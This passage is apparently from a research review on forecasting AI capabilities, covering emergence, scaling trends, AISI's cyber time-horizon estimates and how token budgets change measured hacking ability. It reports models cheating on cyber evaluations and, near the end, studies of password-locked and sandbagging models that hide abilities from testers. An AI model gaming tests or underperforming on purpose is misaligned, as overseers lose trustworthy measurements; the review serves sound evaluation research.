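Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes had nearly the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

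Continuous scores showed the same bend. One of them, the Brier score, improved earlier, but only to the value a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. This early improvement came from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning to choose the right ones.

These four thresholds were close together, with exam knowledge and mathematical reasoning both appearing at a loss of about 2.2. But Du and colleagues found this number after their models had passed it, so it gave no advance warning. Other developers also cannot simply reuse it, because loss depends on the text a model learns from and on how the software splits that text into tokens.

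In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did make forecasts, without training any models. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 existing models and found that one general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation, close to the figure behind the ECI. Three factors together explained about 97%. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, they then fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even where the weaker models did only slightly better than chance, and had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from training compute.

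For the two tasks that weren't arithmetic, the forecasts reached models with at least ten times the compute of any model used for fitting. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about 17 months to increase tenfold. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, again with good results. Part of that test was easy, though, because the strongest models had been able to do these tasks since 2022 and newer ones probably fell on the flat top of the curve. The method also needs a few models that already score above chance, because a curve can't be fitted if every model scores zero.

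That harder case is the one Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model leaves chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move this point earlier still. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the shift, and followed it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt:

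E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the model starts to perform better than chance, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data.

On four benchmarks, the prediction by Snell and colleagues came within 0.1 *nats*, the unit in which they measured loss. In the best cases, it worked using models with a quarter of the compute needed to perform better than chance. METR's 2024 protocol was meant to cover the same fourfold margin, which is about ten months of growth. Stronger models already had the abilities tested, so the researchers could check their predictions but were not forecasting anything unknown.

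### How abrupt skills can add up to smooth progress

Abilities can appear suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed a *quantization model*, in which predicting text consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", that a network either has or lacks. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, larger networks can hold more of these skills, and a task that needs several becomes possible once a network has them all.

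*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) sets out the mathematics for models of this type. If skills are ranked by how much they reduce prediction error, and skill number j contributes in proportion to 1/j^b, then a network that has learned the first k skills has a remaining error roughly proportional to 1/k^(b−1). If b is 2, about 6% of the original error remains after 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. On a logarithmic plot, the error falls in close to a straight line, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

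In this example, learning the hundredth skill removes only 0.006% of the original error. Nobody would notice so small a drop in the loss, even if that skill were the last one needed for a new task. A technique for breaking into computers may be like this, since it rarely helps to predict ordinary text. Wang also shows that a network can skip a valuable skill and learn later ones first, so we can't tell from the total error which skills the network has.

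Researchers don't know whether language divides into such units, but they have watched at least one skill form abruptly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier parts of its input after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At that point it had formed *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. A simpler component, the previous-token head, forms first.

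### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. In an updated version of their survey, Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. In a further experiment with language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the results also fell into separate groups when measured with a continuous score.

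If 30% of training runs at a given model size produce an ability, a developer who trains one model of that size will usually not see it, and might then see it appear suddenly at the next size up. Frontier developers can't afford to train hundreds of copies to measure the odds, so a forecast based on size alone can give only a probability that the next model will have the ability.

A 2025 study by Sun and Wang found no sharp jumps on 12 benchmarks when it pooled thousands of models, perhaps partly because averaging across models can hide jumps in individual runs. Other work from 2025 found jumps that don't depend on how performance is scored. Gu and colleagues found abrupt changes in loss when models learned facts from invented biographies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during training.

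Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction would emerge in each training run. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their seeds and watched for the previous-token head as a sign that induction was coming. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, a lead of about 15% of the training run. The runs where it appeared earliest were almost always the runs where induction came earliest. A rule based on loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

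Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. Its predicted intervals, 300 steps wide, contained the actual time of induction in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The fixed interval failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, but a proportional rule held, with induction appearing after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning sign. If that ratio applied to a large model that gained an ability on day 100 of training, the warning sign would appear on about day 84.

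There is little reason yet to expect that it would. Howe's models had two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and were trained on artificial languages using a single consumer graphics card. The method predicts one ability, whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe also built a language in which the precursor was useful for another reason, and it raised a false alarm in all ten models that could never learn induction. Adding an early behavioural sign removed the false alarms, but nobody knows the corresponding signs for hacking or for help with biological weapons.

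### What carries over to dangerous tasks

The lesson about scoring applies best to dangerous tasks. Repeated failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task when the task has many steps and the test has few attempts. If a model completes a simulated attack 2% of the time, a test of ten attempts will show no successes 82% of the time. Scoring individual steps and running more attempts can both reveal progress earlier, although dangerous tasks take much more time and resources to repeat than arithmetic problems.

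Loss has become less useful as a scaling axis. Du, Snell and their colleagues assumed that a model's abilities follow from its initial training, but developers now get much of their progress from later training and larger token budgets. Ruan and colleagues' approach suits these conditions better because it needs only benchmark scores. It still requires the success curve to keep its shape, and its good results came from ordinary benchmarks.

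Fine-tuning can give warning of a dangerous ability, but it can also show that the ability is already available. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a weak open-weight model succeed at a dangerous task, anyone who has those examples can do the same. The relevant threshold for misuse of open-weight models is therefore when they can do the task after fine-tuning, and testing them only with prompts will make that threshold seem further away than it is.

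## Short cyber tasks: a steady trend that outran its test

Researchers mostly worked out how to forecast performance on arithmetic and exam questions after models already had the abilities. For hacking, testers estimated a trend while models were still improving, so we can compare it with what happened next. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It estimated the pace of progress in November 2025 and revised the estimate in February 2026. In April, two new models exceeded both estimates.

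### How AISI measures hacking skill

The trend comes from AISI's *narrow cyber suite*, a set of self-contained hacking tasks. In each one, the model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. A task might involve attacking a website, breaking weak encryption, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI can score many attempts automatically by checking whether the flag is right.

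The suite has 96 tasks. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides those 70 into four levels.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
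| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on apprentice tasks rising from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% about two years later. Success on expert tasks rose faster. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Some of the difference comes from the testing, since AISI gave recent models up to 50 million tokens on the harder levels. Still, someone watching only the expert tasks would have had at most a year between the first success and a model that solved most of them.

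Four levels are too coarse for a forecast, so AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From these times, it calculates each model's time horizon at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

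For these calculations, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and runs the model with simple supporting software. It knows that both restrictions lead it to underestimate what models can do, but keeps them to compare newer models with older ones. The horizon is therefore better for measuring the speed of progress than for judging what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

### Two estimates of the pace

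In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. The 50% horizon had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described 8 months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time might have been shorter. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months.

Much of the acceleration may have happened a year before AISI reported it, rather than between November and February. The first estimate used models from 2023 onwards, while the second started in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A single curve through the longer period averages slow early progress with faster recent progress.

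The 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI still cautioned that the fitted curve was "not a future prediction".

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month. Both models were far above the two trend lines. AISI later counted them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

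### How late the forecasts were

Suppose that someone had used these trends to predict when a model would reach a two-hour horizon. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, that takes

log₂(120 / 16) ≈ 2.9 doublings

This takes 23 months at one doubling every 8 months, which gives a forecast of September 2027, or 14 months at one every 4.7 months, which gives November 2026.

AISI gives no exact horizon for Mythos Preview. But under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more, so its horizon had almost certainly passed two hours. That was a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. The first forecast was about 17 months too late and the second about seven.

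AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the later version to selected organisations on 7 April, so 7 April is the right release date to use for it.

The starting point is less certain. AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking, so a forecast from its score starts too low. The table also shows forecasts that assume the best model at the time had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

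| Horizon at the end of September 2025 | Two hours, doubling every 8 months | Two hours, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | September 2027 | November 2026 |
| 32 minutes | January 2027 | June 2026 |

Even the earliest of these dates is more than two months after Mythos Preview.

Anyone planning with these estimates would have expected more time than they had. In November 2025, someone starting from a 16-minute horizon and using the first estimate would have expected a two-hour horizon in almost two years, but it came after five months. By February, the new estimate would have suggested nine months, but only two remained. A defence that took six months to build would have seemed likely to be ready in time if started on either date, but it would have been late.

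### How the suite ran out

The longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

Six perfect results give only a weak lower limit on the model's ability, and no upper limit. If the six tasks were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of being able to do all six. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty is about the tasks that AISI didn't include.

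The results set no upper limit on the length of tasks the models could do. They would look the same whether a model could do almost any 12-hour task or almost any 100-hour task, so the upper error bars for both new models became very wide.

A saturated test also doesn't show how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. Two hypothetical models might each succeed at 95% of 12-hour tasks, which is odds of 19 to 1. A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which its odds drop to 4 to 1. If the first model's odds halve each time the task length doubles, its 80% horizon is 57 hours. If the second model's odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, its horizon is 26 hours. Their scores on tasks of up to 12 hours would be almost identical, but with horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the second model is more than five months behind the first.

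At the February pace, horizons would have taken about 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's level to eight hours, which seemed to leave plenty of time to write harder tasks. A sudden jump removes that time, so testers lose their measure of progress just when they most need to know how large the jump was and whether another is coming.

The scores of earlier models have problems too. AISI timed only a few people on the six longest tasks, and those tasks may be unusually easy or hard for AI. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through an unintended shortcut may not have the skill the task was meant to test.

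### Lyptus Research's measurements

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured hacking horizons with different tasks and found a similar pace. Its study grew out of earlier work described in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025). In June 2025, Peters tested models on five benchmarks and found that the horizon doubled roughly every 5 months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Each model had one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

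The larger study had time estimates for 291 tasks and added tasks based on flaws in real software. Ten professional hackers helped calibrate the estimates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. As with AISI's estimates, the pace is much faster when the trend is measured from a later start.

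The best models Lyptus tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours and were above both trend lines. Clark's newsletter came out the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the newest models in this study were already above the trend before the April jump.

The two studies agree much better on the pace of growth than on the level. Going from 6 minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 would mean one doubling every 1.6 months, far faster than either study found. Most of the gap between those two figures must therefore come from differences in the tasks, the time estimates and the testing. A forecaster can cautiously use a doubling time from another task suite, but can't use that suite's starting point.

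Lyptus's tasks were also becoming too short to measure the most capable models. A summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, puts the longest at about 6.8 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had an estimated horizon of 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. That estimate exceeds the length of any task in the study, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

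### METR's software tasks

Some of METR's software tasks involve cybersecurity. Using METR's data, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since the first reasoning models. Including Mythos Preview shortened the estimate only slightly, to 4.0 months.

So the software trend had no comparable break, which might mean the jump was specific to hacking. But METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and its test suite was near the limit of what it could measure. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it published that model's result, so it could have missed a larger jump.

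METR's estimates had also changed for other reasons. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Choices like these affect the result more as a suite saturates.

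The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for these errors, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 4.2 months, that would shift the date of any threshold by about five months, even if the pace is exactly right. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time too.

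Some doublings in task length may also be harder for models than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's hacking tasks follow a similar pattern, models needed little improvement to get through the first third of the doublings between 16 minutes and two hours, and a forecast that counted those doublings in full would predict too late a date.

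METR has since added longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's summary of the press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Capturing a flag is easy to check, and training favours such work, so the hacking trend is a poor guide to the parts of an attack that require judgement and have no clear right answer.

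### A faster trend or a single jump

In May 2026 AISI didn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly two hours and progress then returned to one doubling every 4.7 months, the best horizon in early December would be about 6.5 hours. At the pace between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, one doubling every 2.2 months, it would be about 25 hours. AISI's suite can't measure a horizon that long, and by late November AISI hadn't published a new doubling time.

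In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer ones that models had not saturated. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These estimates aren't fully independent of AISI's, because AISI's tasks are among the benchmarks.

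Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's results therefore look more like a single jump than a faster trend. But the two models came out only two months apart and belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence about the whole field.

Outside hacking, by contrast, some models have advanced faster than earlier trends suggested. One group of researchers measures time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the group's tasks. In November, Claude Fable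 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend in the general ECI.

A single jump explains the hacking results better than a lasting acceleration does, though Lyptus's data suggest that progress was already speeding up before the jump. The later general results make a lasting acceleration plausible too. Dates based on the 4.7-month trend are too late either way. If there was a single jump, a forecaster can keep the old trend and make every date about seven months earlier, but if the acceleration lasts, that correction grows with each new generation of models.

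Longer tasks would help settle the question, but they are hard to write, and more money doesn't fully solve that. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's suite, a member of the METR team described an attempt to build longer tasks with Epoch AI. Models seem to have partly saturated the new set while its designers were still working on it.

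## How token budgets and other elicitation change the measured threshold

AISI measured its hacking trend with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which attackers don't have to follow. When AISI raised the cap, the same models did so much better that the capped scores looked about a year out of date.

### What happens as the budget grows

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, measured this on seven benchmarks. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the five benchmarks outside hacking. They reused AISI's results for the two hacking benchmarks, its short tasks and The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

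Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or 50 to 100 million for hacking. When an attempt grew longer than the model could hold at once, the model summarised the older part and continued from the summary. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, the model could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it learned whether each one was right. The researchers kept these methods simple, so an attacker with better software could probably get better results from the same models.

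They then plotted the success rate against tokens used. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest one they tried. Its last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
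| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual token budget was already close to the largest one tested. HealthBench scores barely changed over nine doublings of the token budget. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems.

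Larger token budgets greatly improved performance on hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only in attempts that used more than 10 million tokens.

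On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept completing more steps as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens. Until late 2025, most models soon got stuck, and a larger budget mainly made the test more expensive.

### Why a cap hides the hardest tasks first

AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the relationship was roughly

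tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

AISI's fitted exponent implies that a task that takes people ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, which implies much steeper growth.

The task The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work. At this ratio, a model capped at 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task that takes an expert longer than about 1 hour 40 minutes. It would fail a five-hour task even if it had every skill the task needed, but it would have enough tokens for every half-hour task. Its success rate would therefore fall as tasks got longer, just as it would if the model lacked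 the skills for longer tasks.

The ratio varies a lot between tasks and models. Mythos Preview, for example, solved hacking tasks of eight hours or more under the 2.5-million-token cap.

A cap can also hide differences between models. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a test that stopped there would have rated them equal.

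This matters for trends because newer models usually make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on the hacking tasks. They also found that newer models solved more of the tasks and did so more consistently, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks, where a token cap is most likely to stop a model before it finishes. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

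### Converting the gain into months

With 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the leading models' hacking horizon is about 14 hours instead of 2. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that difference is worth

log₂(14 / 2) × 4.7 ≈ 2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

Suppose a government wants a defence in place before models reach a 14-hour horizon, and the defence takes nine months to build. The capped trend puts that horizon 13 months away, so the government would plan to start in four months. But anyone who pays for 50 million tokens already has the capability, so the government should have started at least nine months ago.

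The gap between capped and uncapped horizons is growing, so multiplying every capped horizon by seven wouldn't correct for it. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the capped horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the uncapped one doubles about every 2.9, and the gap widens by about 1.5 doublings a year. These figures are rough because the 4.7-month doubling time comes from a longer period.

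The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon, but by July it had a statistical method for estimating one.

Another of AISI's results doesn't have this problem, because both figures are well within the range of the tasks. With the same increase in budget, one recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is 2.6 doublings, or 12 months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research's figure for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At the doubling rate Lyptus estimated, the gain from that fivefold increase equals about 10 months of progress, though here too the higher figure exceeds the longest task.

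Tests with small token budgets can still give warning if testers check them against tests with large ones. METR (2026) suggests that a score at one budget is good enough if scores have leveled off as the budget grows, but misleading if they are still rising. Testers would need to run at least some tasks at several budgets to tell which is true. AISI is trying to predict large-budget results from small-budget runs, but nobody has shown that this works reliably. METR raises one difficulty, which is that a model told it has a small budget may plan differently from one told it has a large one, so the early part of a long run isn't the same as a short run.

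### Where extra tokens don't help

AISI explains the HealthBench result by saying that more compute helps when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. In HealthBench, the model gives medical advice without tools and cannot find out whether the advice is good.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) supports this explanation with a different kind of task. Agents had to write training exercises at the right level of difficulty for another model. When Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.54. Most of the benefit came from having time to test draft exercises on the other model and adjust them.

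Still, HealthBench scores rose by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best. But models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell which was better would lose much of the gain.

Hacking tests have produced a null result too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, but doubling the limit made almost no difference. Running out of tokens doesn't prove that more would have helped, because a stuck model can use up any budget. But this was only one doubling, and the study came out in January 2026, so the model may well predate those that AISI found could benefit from large budgets.

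In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores levelled off at some token budget in every half-year period studied. The gain per token showed no consistent trend over time, but the budget at which scores peaked generally grew. Many of the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, so the findings may not apply to long hacking tasks.

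### Many short attempts or one long one

Testers can spend a token budget on one long attempt or on several fresh ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches on coding problems and found that, after the first few summaries of the agents' earlier work, continuing improved results no faster than restarting repeatedly and keeping the best result.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the attempts are independent, 14 of the shorter ones use 28 million tokens in total and give a 51% chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs to succeed only once could therefore prefer many short attempts to a single long one.

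The calculation fails if the 5% average comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves and many hard ones that it never solves, because repeating short attempts then solves no additional tasks. The 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are probably among the hard ones, so testers who run only short attempts would not see the model solve them, however often they repeated the test.

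### What the tokens cost an attacker

At the budgets AISI has tested, cost is a weak barrier. Attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. In December, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) put the cost of the fastest successful run on AISI's hardest range at about $50.

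Cost matters more for tasks further beyond a model's reach, because each equal gain in success rate requires doubling the token budget again. At 5.4 points per doubling, going from 30% to 50% would take about 650 million tokens, or $560 at the Opus price. A task that needed ten doublings beyond 50 million tokens would cost about $43,000 per attempt. A criminal group might pay that for one valuable target, but not for thousands of ordinary targets.

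In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Heelan (2026) argues that attackers will soon be limited mainly by how many tokens they can use over time, rather than by how many hackers they employ. If so, falling prices would make the capability available to more attackers even if models stopped improving. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index falls about 73-fold a year, though the figure ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on the method. Even at 27-fold, the $43,000 attempt would cost about $1,600 a year later.

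At AISI's average price, running all 96 of its short tasks five times costs about $4,800 per model. A government can afford that, so cost is a poor reason to test these tasks only with small token budgets.

### Tools and later training

A larger token budget is one way to improve a trained model's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared several other techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using a measure called *compute-equivalent gain*. If a technique makes a model trained with compute C perform as well as a model trained with compute C′ without the technique, its gain is C′/C.

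| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training the model to use tools such as a calculator | More than 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Software that lets the model plan, act and learn from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
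| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. With training compute growing fivefold a year, gains of 5 and 20 equal about 12 and 22 months of growth. Even a gain of 5 exceeds the fourfold safety margin in METR's 2024 protocol. Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar buffer, with safeguards that start before a model reaches a dangerous level.

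They took their numbers from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single number. Most techniques also helped only with certain kinds of task. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic, while more training compute tends to make it better at everything.

Newer estimates are of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla cites a gain of about 10 for reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla's own analysis looks at how far extra computing at test time can replace training. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a larger model that used 111,000, about 14 times as many. (The article describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.)

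By Ruiloba Portilla's figure, AISI's 20-fold increase in tokens, from 2.5 million to 50 million, is worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. At the current growth rate, training compute takes 17 months to increase that much, or about eight if we also count better algorithms. The 13 months from AISI's time horizons lies between the two. But Ruiloba Portilla's figure comes from a set of science questions, so the match may be partly luck.

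The software around a model, called a *scaffold*, also affects how well the model uses its tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 5,000 tokens, the model solved 93% when it could run and revise its code, 78% when it picked the best of several independent answers, and 73% when it only reasoned. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 58% by revising and 80% by picking the best answer. A tester who chose a scaffold using 1,000-token runs would have chosen the wrong one for 5,000-token runs.

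People benefit from better scaffolds too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that beginners with eight hours and an August 2025 chatbot struggled with the harder hacking challenges. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with agents that run commands. The models also improved in between, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the better scaffolds.

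Developers may also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better by chance about one time in five, so that result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the early version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety test therefore needs to cover the version that a developer releases.

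### Recovering a hidden ability

Testers normally can't know whether they have found everything a model can do. Researchers have therefore hidden an ability in a model on purpose and checked whether elicitation can recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough, and sometimes it also unlocked abilities hidden behind other passwords. When they had no examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning on those scores still often worked.

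Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do it reliably. Changing the prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training the models did, even with a single correct example. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

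Real models may recognise tests or underperform on purpose in ways that are harder to undo than these planted behaviours. The method also needs correct examples or a reliable way to score answers. Testers can produce these for a hacking task an expert has already solved, but they may have neither for an attack no human knows how to carry out.

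## Simulated network attacks: gradual steps and sudden completion

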